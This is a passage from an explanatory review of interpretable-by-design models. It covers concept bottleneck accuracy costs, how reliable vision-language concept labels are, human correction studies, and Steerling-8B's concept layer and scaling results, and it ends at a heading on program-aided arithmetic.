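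The method reached 73.90% on ImageNet and 76.92% on birds. It reached only 84.23% on 102 kinds of flower, while several earlier concept models exceed 94%. Cagliyan and colleagues warn against direct comparisons because the image networks differ. They also don't test an unrestricted classifier built on Qwen3-VL's image features, so it is unknown how much the captions reduce accuracy. A ResNet-50 would be a poor substitute for that classifier because Qwen3-VL is much larger and newer.

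The researchers call the design "leakage-free" by construction. It does block hidden numerical signals but, as with hard scores, the model could still recognise the species and report its typical red crest even when a branch hides it. Deleting the species name doesn't remove the crest from the caption, so the text classifier can still use it. A person can at least compare the caption with the photograph and notice the mistake, which is much harder with 2,648 decimal scores.

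### Machine labels compared with human labels

Some image-text models apply even simple concepts poorly. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models the concept lists that people had used and compared the models' labels with people's. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that match people's, and recall is the share of people's positive labels that the model's labels match.

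| Model that assigns the labels | Simple 3D shapes: precision / recall | Celebrity faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The low figures for shapes are surprising, because the concepts are basic colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suggest that the computer-generated pictures look too unlike the models' training images. Grounding DINO's results on birds may be too favourable. If the experiment kept VLG-CBM's rule of searching for a concept only in images of the classes it was assigned to, and used the usual human labels, which are identical for every bird of a species, the rule itself would have prevented most false positives.

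De Santis and colleagues found lower agreement for GPT-4.1, a newer model. It matched crowdworkers' bird labels 69.46% of the time when it saw 25 images in a grid and 74.00% when it saw one image at a time, which would have cost 25 times as much. The crowdworkers' labels are too noisy to make perfect agreement a sensible target, but always answering "absent" would match about 90% of them on a plain random sample.

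Poor concept labels reduce accuracy surprisingly little. *Clarity* compared concept scores from CLIP with scores from a predictor trained on human labels, using the same image network and 312 bird attributes for both. CLIP barely distinguished birds that had an attribute from birds that didn't, with an area under the curve of 0.540, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The trained predictor scored 0.882. Yet when each model used only about 4% of the attributes per image, a larger version of the CLIP-based model identified 76.4% of birds and its human-trained counterpart identified 77.5%. About 18% of the attributes the CLIP-based model used were correct, compared with 54% for its counterpart.

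Post-hoc models did worse, with only 10.9% of their selected attributes correct. A model in the same study that selected nearly every attribute scored 10.6%, so the post-hoc selection was close to random. The label-free model identified 74% of birds correctly, but only 0.06% of the attributes it selected were correct. This is so far below chance that it suggests the model's scores don't translate sensibly into "present" and "absent", not merely that it recognises attributes badly.

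The difference matters to people who read the explanations. In the study, 50 participants saw the concepts a model had used and rated whether its answer was right, on a scale from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). The average rating was 0.79 for models trained on human labels and −0.03 for CLIP-based models.

More training data won't necessarily correct for errors in the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that systematic mistakes don't cancel out as random ones can. If an image-text model marks "clouds" in every photograph that shows sky, a network trained on its labels will learn to do the same, however many photographs are in the training set.

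### Does the gap grow with the task?

The best current evidence does not show the accuracy cost rising steadily with the number of classes. De Santis and colleagues tested three data sets with five contributing concepts. The models in each row below share the same base network. They also repeated their method with InternVL3.5, an openly available multimodal model, instead of GPT-4.1.

| Task | Classes | Unrestricted accuracy | Cost, label-free | Cost, GPT-4.1 labels | Cost, InternVL3.5 labels |
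|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 79.4% | 17.9 points | 6.6 points | 12.0 points |
| Birds | 200 | 76.7% | 18.6 points | 3.0 points | 5.3 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.2% | 14.0 points | 4.0 points | 19.4 points |

With GPT-4.1, the loss in accuracy was largest on the skin-lesion task, which has only seven classes. The exact loss is uncertain because the test has only about 1,500 images and some lesions are much rarer than others. When every type of lesion counts equally, the loss falls from 6.6 to 5.2 points, which is still the largest of the three tasks.

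The last column shows how accuracy can drop sharply on a large task. InternVL3.5 tended to give different dictionary entries similar, generic names. Merging near-duplicates left 1,768 concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648, and the accuracy loss rose from 4 points to 19. The bird list also shrank by about a third, but its accuracy loss rose by only 2 points. ImageNet probably needs a larger and more precise vocabulary, so vague names and unreliable labels do more harm. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may also reduce the loss on the smaller tasks, where separating the classes takes less information.

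These results are much weaker evidence about the effect of difficulty, because the unrestricted networks are right 76% to 79% of the time on all three tasks, so by that measure the tasks are about equally hard. In the experiments of Tapli and colleagues, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the 100 ImageNet classes and by 11.9 points on Places365, where even the unrestricted classifier is wrong more than half the time. That fits the idea that accuracy falls more on harder tasks, but the two models weren't matched for the number of concepts they used, and Places365 has more classes as well as harder ones.

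## Can human correction recover lost accuracy?

The comparisons so far have tested each model alone. In a hospital, a radiologist may check the x-ray and the model's findings before anyone uses the grade. If correcting a finding improves the grade, a concept model that is slightly less accurate alone could still produce better grades in practice. To show this, an experimenter would have to compare the same radiologist using the concept model and using an unrestricted model, and also test the radiologist and both models alone.

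An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value and recomputes the answer. In an invented example, the x-ray network predicts a large bone spur on the inner side of the shin bone and no narrowing of the joint space, and gives a grade of 1.6 on the scale from 0 to 3. The radiologist sees that the apparent spur is an artefact of the image, so she changes that finding to zero and leaves the other nine alone. The small final network then computes a new grade from the ten numbers, say 0.7. With an unrestricted model, she could only accept 1.6 or replace it with her own grade.

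### What perfect correction achieves

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted findings with the labels recorded in the data set. They corrected the findings in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had improved grades most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten findings lowered the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This gain is large compared with the 0.023 difference between the best bottleneck and the unrestricted model without corrections.

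The training scheme affected how much correction helped. The independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the other bottleneck models without corrections, but more accurate once all ten findings were corrected. Its final network was the only one trained on the human labels, so the corrections gave it the kind of input it had seen in training. A designer who chooses a training scheme by its accuracy without corrections may therefore choose one that benefits less from them.

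Correction can even make a model less accurate if its concept scores no longer measure what their names suggest. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with a concept weight of 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted findings with the true values slightly increased its error. They also found, but could not explain, that corrections helped less when the final network was a single linear layer, although that version was about as accurate as the nonlinear one before any correction.

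In the bird task, the researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. Correcting the joint model was awkward because its final layer received raw scores, which have no fixed value for "yes". The researchers used a score near the top of the training range for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no". The version that passed probabilities to the final layer responded better to corrections, although it was less accurate without them.

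These simulations assume that the person correcting the model always supplies the recorded label. That is unrealistic for birds, because anyone who knew all 112 of a species' typical attributes would already know the species. It is more realistic for x-rays, because a single radiologist recorded most of the findings, while two radiologists assigned each grade and consulted a third to settle some disagreements. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only studies with people could establish it.

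### Correction by real people

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two such studies with online participants from the UK. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as "white throat" and "striped chest". The participants weren't experts in either task. Each judged ten items, and the five most accurate people in each group won £5.

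The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, though near the end of the bird study they filled the smaller groups first. One group worked alone, and another saw only the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could also switch those concepts on or off and watch the answer change. The researchers chose each person's ten items so that the model was right on eight.

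| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone, on the same mix | 80% | 80% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did better than people without support. Letting people correct the concepts helped almost no more than just showing them, and neither group with concepts was significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the model's answer. The concepts did help people reject some of the model's wrong answers. On emails that the model misjudged, people who saw concepts they couldn't correct were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

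About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did so. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the group's average accuracy rose to 86%, which was significantly higher than with the answer alone, but only just ($p = 0.049$). But people who choose to make corrections may also be more careful in general. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion didn't significantly raise accuracy on emails. That doesn't rule out the explanation, since care could matter more when people judge unfamiliar birds.

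Even perfect correction would have raised the email model's accuracy by only about one point on its full test set, from 92.3% with its own concepts to about 93% with the recorded ones. It would have raised the sparrow model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, but 100% is easy to reach because the labels come from the species and the researchers had picked six concepts on which the two species differ. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected sparrow concepts and only 5% of the correctly detected ones, but this still left two thirds of the errors in place.

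Confusing names may have made correction less effective. The data set labels one of the six sparrow concepts "brown crown", and the detector learned from those labels. But the researchers renamed the concept "crested head" for participants and told them to look for a small tuft of feathers. A person who saw a brown crown without a tuft could reasonably switch the concept off, which would push the model towards the wrong species.

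The comparison with the model alone also depends on the choice of items. The email model is normally right far more often than the 80% of the time that participants saw in the study. If people who saw its concepts were as accurate as in the study, both when the model was right and when it was wrong, they would reach about 85% on a normal mix of emails, seven points below the model alone. The figure could be higher, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult emails and because people might rely more on a model that was right more often. Still, it is quite possible that human correction would make an accurate model's results less accurate.

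Earlier studies don't settle the question. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Jack Furby and colleagues in which correcting concepts seemed to help people play blackjack, particularly when the model was often wrong. However, each group had only 13 people. Furby and colleagues also tested people with expertise in dermatology on realistic images. That experiment had no group working without support and none that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show how much correction contributed.

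### Mistakes and time

A correction helps only if the person is more likely than the network to be right about the concept. Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model differed from the species labels on about four attributes per photograph. Crowdworkers agreed with those labels 82% of the time, so a crowdworker who replaced every attribute would differ from them on about 20. Many of those 20 answers would accurately describe the photograph, but they would still make a final layer trained on the species labels more likely to misidentify the bird.

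Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide when to ask a person, either about a concept or about the final answer. Their method penalises each mistake by 1, whoever makes it, and each request for help by a further amount $\lambda$. The best policy is then to ask whenever

$$P(\text{person wrong}) + \lambda < P(\text{model wrong}).$$

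If the person is wrong 20% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the model should request a correction only when its own chance of error is above 25%. This rule avoids many harmful corrections, but the model has to estimate both chances of error well.

The experiments also show that the combined accuracy of a person and a model can be misleading. When Pugnana and colleagues set a very low penalty for asking for help on artificial data, the model passed every final decision to a simulated person who was always right. The combined accuracy was 100%, although the model contributed nothing to the answers.

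$\lambda$ is meant to account for the time people spend on corrections, but the researchers choose its value instead of measuring that time. Time is likely to matter with long lists of concepts. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to avoid overloading participants, who made only about one change per sparrow. Checking 112 attributes in every photograph could easily take longer than looking up the bird in a field guide.

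### Inputs unlike the training data

Correction might be most valuable when a model receives unfamiliar inputs, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) by adding random black and white specks to photographs and then correcting concepts using the true labels.

An ordinary concept model recovered all of its lost accuracy. Correcting a concept sets its score to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the photograph. Once every concept is corrected, the final layer receives the same numbers for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, so the noise can't affect the answer.

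Concept embedding models did not recover, because correcting a concept does not remove the extra information in its vector. When the photograph is noisy, that information can be unlike anything the final layer was trained on, and it continues to distort the answer even after a person corrects every concept. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning* and found the same weakness in other models with side channels.

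A designer with an incomplete list of concepts has to choose between adding a side channel, which makes up for the missing concepts and raises accuracy on familiar inputs, and leaving it out so that human correction stays reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM. It represents each concept by a fixed vector, which is the same for every photograph, plus a variable vector computed from the photograph:

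$$v = v_{\text{fixed}} + (1 - H(p))\,v_{\text{variable}}.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and $H(p)$ is its entropy in bits. At $p = 0.5$ the entropy is 1, so the variable part disappears. At $p = 0.97$ it keeps about 80% of its strength. The network tends to be less certain about concepts in noisy photographs, so the formula reduces the side channel when that channel is most likely to mislead. As in the embedding model, a correction selects the "present" or "absent" version of the concept.

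With a random quarter of the bird concepts, MixCEM identified 74.5% of clean photographs, about as many as the embedding model and 18 percentage points more than the ordinary concept model. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to 48 points higher than the embedding model's, but it didn't always return to its level on clean photographs. Noise also greatly reduced accuracy before any correction. With specks on 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of birds and the embedding model 24.1%. All these corrections came from the true labels, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may fail if the noise also prevents a person from recognising the concept.

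### When correction makes up for the loss

Suppose an unrestricted model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a concept model in 85. To make up the difference, corrections must fix at least five more answers than they spoil. If people have time to review only ten cases, chosen at random, and their corrections raise accuracy on those by 20 points, they recover only two of the five lost answers. Reviewing the cases in which the model is least certain instead would help, because more of those answers are likely to be wrong.

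A person can also overrule an unrestricted model, so the concept model has to benefit more from human help to make up for lost accuracy. In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues hid the concepts from some people rather than testing a separate unrestricted model, but the results give a rough idea of how much accuracy correctable concepts could be worth. People who saw only the model's answer were right about 85% of the time when it was right and 55% when it was wrong. At those rates, each additional point of model accuracy would raise their accuracy by 0.3 points, so an unrestricted model would have to be about 13 points more accurate than the concept model to give them the four-point advantage of correctable concepts. This is encouraging for concept models, but the four-point difference wasn't statistically significant, and people would probably trust a more accurate model more.

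Correction also can't supply a concept that isn't on the list. In Skirzyński and colleagues' cartoon-robot experiment, the model with the less complete list was less accurate than the unrestricted network even when given the true concept values, so even perfect human correction would not have recovered all the lost accuracy. Correction is therefore most likely to make up for a loss when the list is nearly complete and the network's main weakness is detecting concepts that people easily recognise. Knee x-rays may well meet these conditions, but no controlled comparison has shown that radiologists grade them better with a correctable model than with an unrestricted one.

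## What does it cost to build readable parts into a language model?

A bird model chooses once among 200 species, and a designer can hope to list most of the attributes that separate them. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts. Steerling-8B chooses among 100,281 tokens at each position in a text. The right choice can depend on the topic, but also on grammar, a name from three pages earlier or a digit in a telephone number.

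After "The capital of Australia is", concepts such as "geography" and "capital cities" make city names likely, but they don't separate Canberra from Sydney. If a list of concepts leaves twenty equally likely next words where the full text leaves four, the list loses $\ln 20 - \ln 4 = 1.61$ nats per word. A designer could add "Canberra" as a concept, but a list that covered every name and fact would be about as long as the vocabulary.

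Seventeen yes-or-no signals have $2^{17}$, or 131,072, combinations, which is enough to number every token, so storage capacity isn't the obstacle. The problem is that such signals would be a code for the answer, and a person couldn't check them any more than the leaky scores in image models. Designers have therefore either added a side channel for whatever the concepts omit or tried to make the network's internal operations readable without relying on a list of concepts to carry all the information.

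### Concept layers for text

Sorting texts into a few classes is much like sorting photographs. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for judging reviews and for sorting news into topics such as sport and business. A short list of concepts can cover most of what such a label depends on, so a concept layer need not reduce accuracy much on these tasks.

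Generating text is harder, and for that task the same design has a second path of unnamed numbers. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that adversarial training removes information about the concepts from this path. One network tries to recover the concepts from the unnamed numbers, while the main model is trained to prevent this. If this works, the unnamed path can supply grammar and detail but not, for example, the sentiment of a review. Switching the sentiment concept from positive to negative should then produce a negative review, because the unnamed path has no copy of the old sentiment that could override the change.

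Gao and colleagues count models with side channels as interpretable by design, but say that these models trade some fidelity for capability. So, as with images, a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the named concepts were enough.

### Readable operations

Another approach is to make most of a network's weights zero. If a unit has 2,000 inputs and all but ten of its weights are zero, a person can trace its output to ten other units. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach with language models in November 2025. They warn that strong sparsity can make training harder and limit what a network can express. The result of comparing sparse and dense networks also depends on what the experimenter holds equal. Ordinary hardware saves little time on scattered zeros, so a sparse network could match a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights and still need far more computation to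 train.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, keeps the usual number of weights but changes what the units compute. A standard feed-forward layer, the part of a language model that processes each position separately, produces numbers with no fixed meaning. Oskin's layer first computes two lists of numbers between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, from its input. It then combines them as

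$$h = [\,A \odot B\,;\; A \odot (1-B)\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The first half reads as "A and B", and the second as "A but not B". If a unit detects a comparative adjective with strength 0.9 and a question with strength 0.1, then "comparative and question" is 0.09 and "comparative but not question" is 0.81.

A value of 0.5 would be hard to read, so training penalises values $v$ that are far from both 0 and 1. Averaged over many inputs, the penalty is

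$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}(v),$$

where $\mu$ is the unit's average value. A useful detector that is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. A dead unit that always gives 0 also has a penalty of zero, and training can reach that state more easily. In Oskin's experiments, a strong penalty produced dead units and ruined the model's quality. Adding a second penalty on units whose values vary too little restored both quality and readability. Without that repair, an experimenter could have blamed readability for damage that came from a badly chosen training objective.

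Oskin reports that the resulting model matches a conventional one in quality. Decisive detectors that respond to context make up 78% of the feed-forward inputs $A$ and $B$ and 50% of the corresponding values in the attention layers, which move information between positions. Only about half of the feed-forward detectors write something that decodes to a recognisable category of words, so it is easier to see when a unit is active than to name its effect. The layers also receive the model's full internal vector, and ordinary weights determine what each unit detects. The reported parity therefore supports the claim that readable operations can be as powerful as ordinary ones, but it doesn't show whether an answer can depend on a readable step alone.

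Oskin also made units easier to edit by discouraging them from being active together, again with no reported loss of quality. He expects this to make the model worse at handling unfamiliar combinations, because units no longer share building blocks, but he hasn't measured this.

The Backpack language model, a 2023 design by John Hewitt and colleagues, has its readable part at the output. According to Gao and colleagues, it stores several fixed vectors for each word, one for each sense, and predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors. Oskin reports that it matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The network that chooses the weights remains opaque, as does the x-ray network's detection of bone spurs.

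### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs trained its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, on 1.35 trillion tokens. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order.

The researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training set in passages of typically about 150 tokens. People then checked a sample of 100 concepts, seeing only the most characteristic words for each. The words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were judged incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a later blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50. The machine-written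 names are reasonable on average, but the researchers did not validate every concept.

Just before choosing a token, the network has an internal vector $h$. The concept layer divides it into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Each token's score, or logit, is the sum of contributions from the three parts:

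$$\ell_y = s_{\text{named}} + s_{\text{unnamed}} + s_{\text{residual}}.$$

Each contribution is the dot product of one part with $W_y$, the vector of output weights for token $y$. For example, the contribution of the named concepts is $s_{\text{named}} = \hat{k}\cdot W_y$. If the named concepts contribute 2 to "Canberra" and the other two parts contribute 3 and 1, its logit is 6, and a person can divide the 2 further among the individual named concepts.

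Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the first equation gives $\bar{h} = h$. The layer takes the vector apart and rebuilds it exactly, so it removes no information when the model is in use. The unnamed concepts and the residual are side channels that together can carry anything the named concepts omit.

The layer can still lower performance because it uses computing power and training must also teach the network to detect concepts. Training also randomly removes parts of the residual so that the network relies on it less. These effects could well be small, and they are different from the performance lost when a model must rely on a list of concepts alone.

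### What the scaling runs measure

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models of various sizes, with and without the concept layer. For each amount of compute, they estimated the loss at the best model size. They then fitted $L = aC^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and a more negative $\alpha$ means that loss falls faster as compute increases. They used a separate formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The ranges below are 90% intervals. Autoregressive and diffusion models use different measures of loss.

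| Model | Loss exponent | Estimated limit of the loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, unrestricted | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Autoregressive, with concept layer | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion, unrestricted | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion, with concept layer | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

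The researchers conclude that the concept layer causes a "small, fixed" offset in scaling, and that it doesn't hurt performance more as models grow. But this offset is a difference between scaling exponents, so the relative gap in loss would change with compute. For autoregressive models, the exponents differ by 0.010, so each tenfold increase in compute would lower the concept model's loss by about 2.3% relative to the unrestricted model's. For diffusion models, the figure would be about 4.3%. If these trends continued, the models with the concept layer would eventually outperform the unrestricted ones.

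Madsen and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation for the steeper slopes. The concept library stays the same size in every model, so the concept layer holds about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This overhead makes the small concept models perform unusually poorly, which exaggerates how quickly the larger ones improve. Larger models do benefit from the shrinking overhead, but it also makes the exponents an unreliable guide to how much worse the concept models still perform.

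The estimated limits also call for caution. Taken literally, they imply that adding a concept layer would lower the best achievable loss by about 0.7 nats, but the layer computes its concepts from the same text as the rest of the network, so it can't add information about the next token. The intervals for the limits are wide and overlap within each pair.

The concept layer also makes the estimated best model size grow faster with compute. With ten times as much compute, the best size for an autoregressive model grows about 3.4-fold without the layer and 4.2-fold with it. The corresponding exponents are 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) and 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698). For diffusion models, the layer raises the exponent from 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) to 0.686, which is still within the interval for models without the layer.

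The compute budgets span about a 50-fold range, which is less than two orders of magnitude, although the researchers describe it as "three orders of magnitude". The budgets they list run from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for unrestricted models, and from $10^{19}$ to $3.09\times10^{20}$ for models with the layer. Each curve is based on four budgets, and only three of them are nearly equal for both kinds of model (about $10^{19}$, $3\times10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$). The differences in loss at these three budgets would be the most useful figures. The researchers plot the losses in graphs, but their table of results lists exponents and limits, not differences in loss.

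Steerling-8B used $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs. The researchers used the smaller diffusion models with the concept layer to predict a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. The error was 0.11 nats, compared with 0.47 for a simple power law. Still, at the fitted exponent of −0.072, reducing the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 1.8 times as much compute. The prediction was also based only on models with the concept layer, so it doesn't show how well an unrestricted model of the same size would have done.

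### Comparison with other 8-billion-parameter models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which they say used 2 to 16 times more compute, and report that it comes within about 10% of those models' average performance. They did not run the direct test, which would be to train an unrestricted version of Steerling-8B on the same data. The first column of figures below is the average accuracy they give for seven tests, and the second leaves out the two mathematics tests.

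| Model | All seven tests | Five tests without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The other six models average 57.8% on all seven tests, about six points more than Steerling-8B, whose score is about 11% lower than theirs. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from mathematics. On the five non-mathematics tests, its average is the lowest in the table. A late stage of training with extra mathematics and code helped raise its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%.

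This gap doesn't show how much readability hurts or helps performance. Steerling-8B had less compute, which could explain much of its shortfall. Its developers also hid too much of the text late in its main training, a decision unrelated to concepts. As a result, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the later stage repaired the damage. The other developers also ran their own evaluations, possibly under different conditions.

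The gap was wider after the models were trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six tests, while five other models averaged 45.4%, so its score was 26% lower in relative terms. The claim of being within 10% therefore applies to the base model, not to the version that answers users' questions.

### How much of a prediction comes from named concepts?

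Madsen and colleagues measure *concept contribution* as

$$\frac{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}| + |s_{\text{residual}}|}.$$

The average score for the Steerling-8B base model is 0.876, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. But the numerator includes both named and unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contribute 6, unnamed concepts 1 and the residual 1, the score is $7/8$, or 0.875. Swapping the first two contributions gives the same score, although named concepts then supply only an eighth of the total. The named share could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 87.6%, and the researchers don't report the split.

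The score can also understate the residual's effect when contributions have opposite signs. If the other contributions are 4 and −3 and the residual is 1, the score is again 0.875, but the logit is 2, and removing the residual would halve it.

One of the company's own experiments shows that the concept contribution score can rise without the named concepts contributing more. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers compared a compressed set of vectors for the unnamed concepts with a full set. The full set raised the score from about 0.80 to 0.90 but didn't change how well the named concepts matched their names. Performance on language tasks stayed about the same.

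The training labels also limit what the named concepts can supply. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the correct named concepts are the same at every position in it. A model that predicted tokens from these labels alone would give "the" the same probability everywhere in a sentence. Training teaches the unnamed channel to reproduce $h$ minus the part that the correct labels explain, and this remainder includes everything that distinguishes one position from another. The model's own concept scores can vary from token to token, so the named channel may carry more than the topic. But some of that variation could be leakage, because a score for "sport" might also encode which word should come next.

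The most informative test of the side channels removed the residual. Without it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a clearly higher loss throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, was about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. It still had its unnamed concepts, and a model with only named concepts would probably do worse.

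Part of this loss may be because the researchers compressed the unnamed channel to at most 256 independent directions, while the model's internal vectors have 2,304 dimensions. A wider channel might have recovered some accuracy, but it would have been no easier to read. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B because removing it hurt performance too much.

Other experiments are more encouraging for readability. Early in training, the researchers replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones, and they compared two schedules for phasing this out. Continuing the replacement half the time raised the match between concepts and their names from about 2.6 to 3.7 out of 5, as rated by a language model. With the side channels in place, this had no visible effect on language performance.

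Making the readable parts respond to a person's changes also had little effect on accuracy. Before the later training stage, about a third of the tested concepts never became active when the researchers added their vectors to the network, no matter how strongly. The researchers then trained the network to respond to these additions. In a controlled run, this training left average accuracy on five tests almost unchanged, at 51.9% compared with 52.0%, and improved the expression of the chosen concept and the quality of the text.

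All the Steerling-8B measurements here come from Guide Labs, which also offers the model through its own product. The company has released the model, so other researchers can repeat the tests, report the named and unnamed shares separately, and measure the effect of switching off each channel.

### Substituting readable features into a trained model

Researchers can also start with an unrestricted language model and describe its internal vectors afterwards with a sparse autoencoder, as De Santis and colleagues did for image networks. If the experimenter puts the autoencoder's approximation $\hat{h}$ in place of each vector $h$ and runs the rest of the model as usual, the rise in loss is

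$$\Delta L = L(\hat{h}) - L(h).$$

The substitution test measures how much information the model was using that the features miss. It deliberately leaves out the error $h - \hat{h}$. Adding the error back would restore $h$, as the residual does in Steerling-8B, and return the loss to its original value, which would hide what the features miss.

A small rise in loss can still mean a large drop in capability. Using Guide Labs' exponent of −0.060 for how an autoregressive model's loss scales with compute, a 5% increase in loss is equivalent to training an unrestricted model with less than half the compute.

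The rise can overstate how much requiring readable features hurts performance, because the later layers learned to work with $h$ and never adapted to $\hat{h}$. It can also understate the harm, because features can be unreadable even when only a few are active at a time. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and random versions did as well as fully trained ones on some tests.

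An outside researcher could apply the same kind of test to Steerling-8B by removing the residual and then the unnamed concepts, recording the loss each time. Steerling-8B has had some training with parts of its residual missing, so the first result would be fairly easy to interpret. It has had no such training without the unnamed concepts, so measuring what the named concepts can do alone would probably require further training with only those concepts available.

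## Why can executable programs raise accuracy?

Steerling-8B needs side channels because no list of concepts written in advance covers everything a text may need. Programming languages largely avoid this problem because a model can define whatever variables and steps the question requires. If an interpreter runs the program and the output is used as the answer, the program is also a true bottleneck.

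For example, a bakery bakes 6,480 loaves, sends out 47 crates of 96 loaves and gets 138 loaves back. How many loaves does it have? A language model could answer in prose: 47 crates of 96 loaves make 4,512 loaves, which leaves 1,968, and the returned loaves bring the total to 2,106. It could also write a short program:

```
baked = 6480
sent = 47 * 96
returned = 138
answer = baked - sent + returned
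```

In prose, the model has to produce every digit of 4,512 itself, and if it writes 4,412, the final answer will be 2,206. In the program, it only copies numbers from the question and chooses the operations, and the interpreter does the arithmetic exactly. But the interpreter also runs any mistakes the model writes into the program. If the last line ends in `- returned`, the result is 1,830, with no warning.

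Suppose that a problem takes eight calculations and that the model gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors. All eight are then right $0.97^8 \approx 78\%$ of the time. Let $a$ be the chance that the model sets up the solution correctly in prose, and $b$ the chance that it writes a correct program. The program is more accurate whenever

$$b > a \times 0.97^8.$$

If $a$ is 95%, a model working in prose gets the right answer 74% of the time, so a model that writes a correct program 80% of the time gains six points by using programs instead. On a problem with a single calculation, the model would be right 92% of the time in prose and would lose 12 points by writing a program. Any gain comes from better computation, not from new information about the answer.

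### The 2022 experiments

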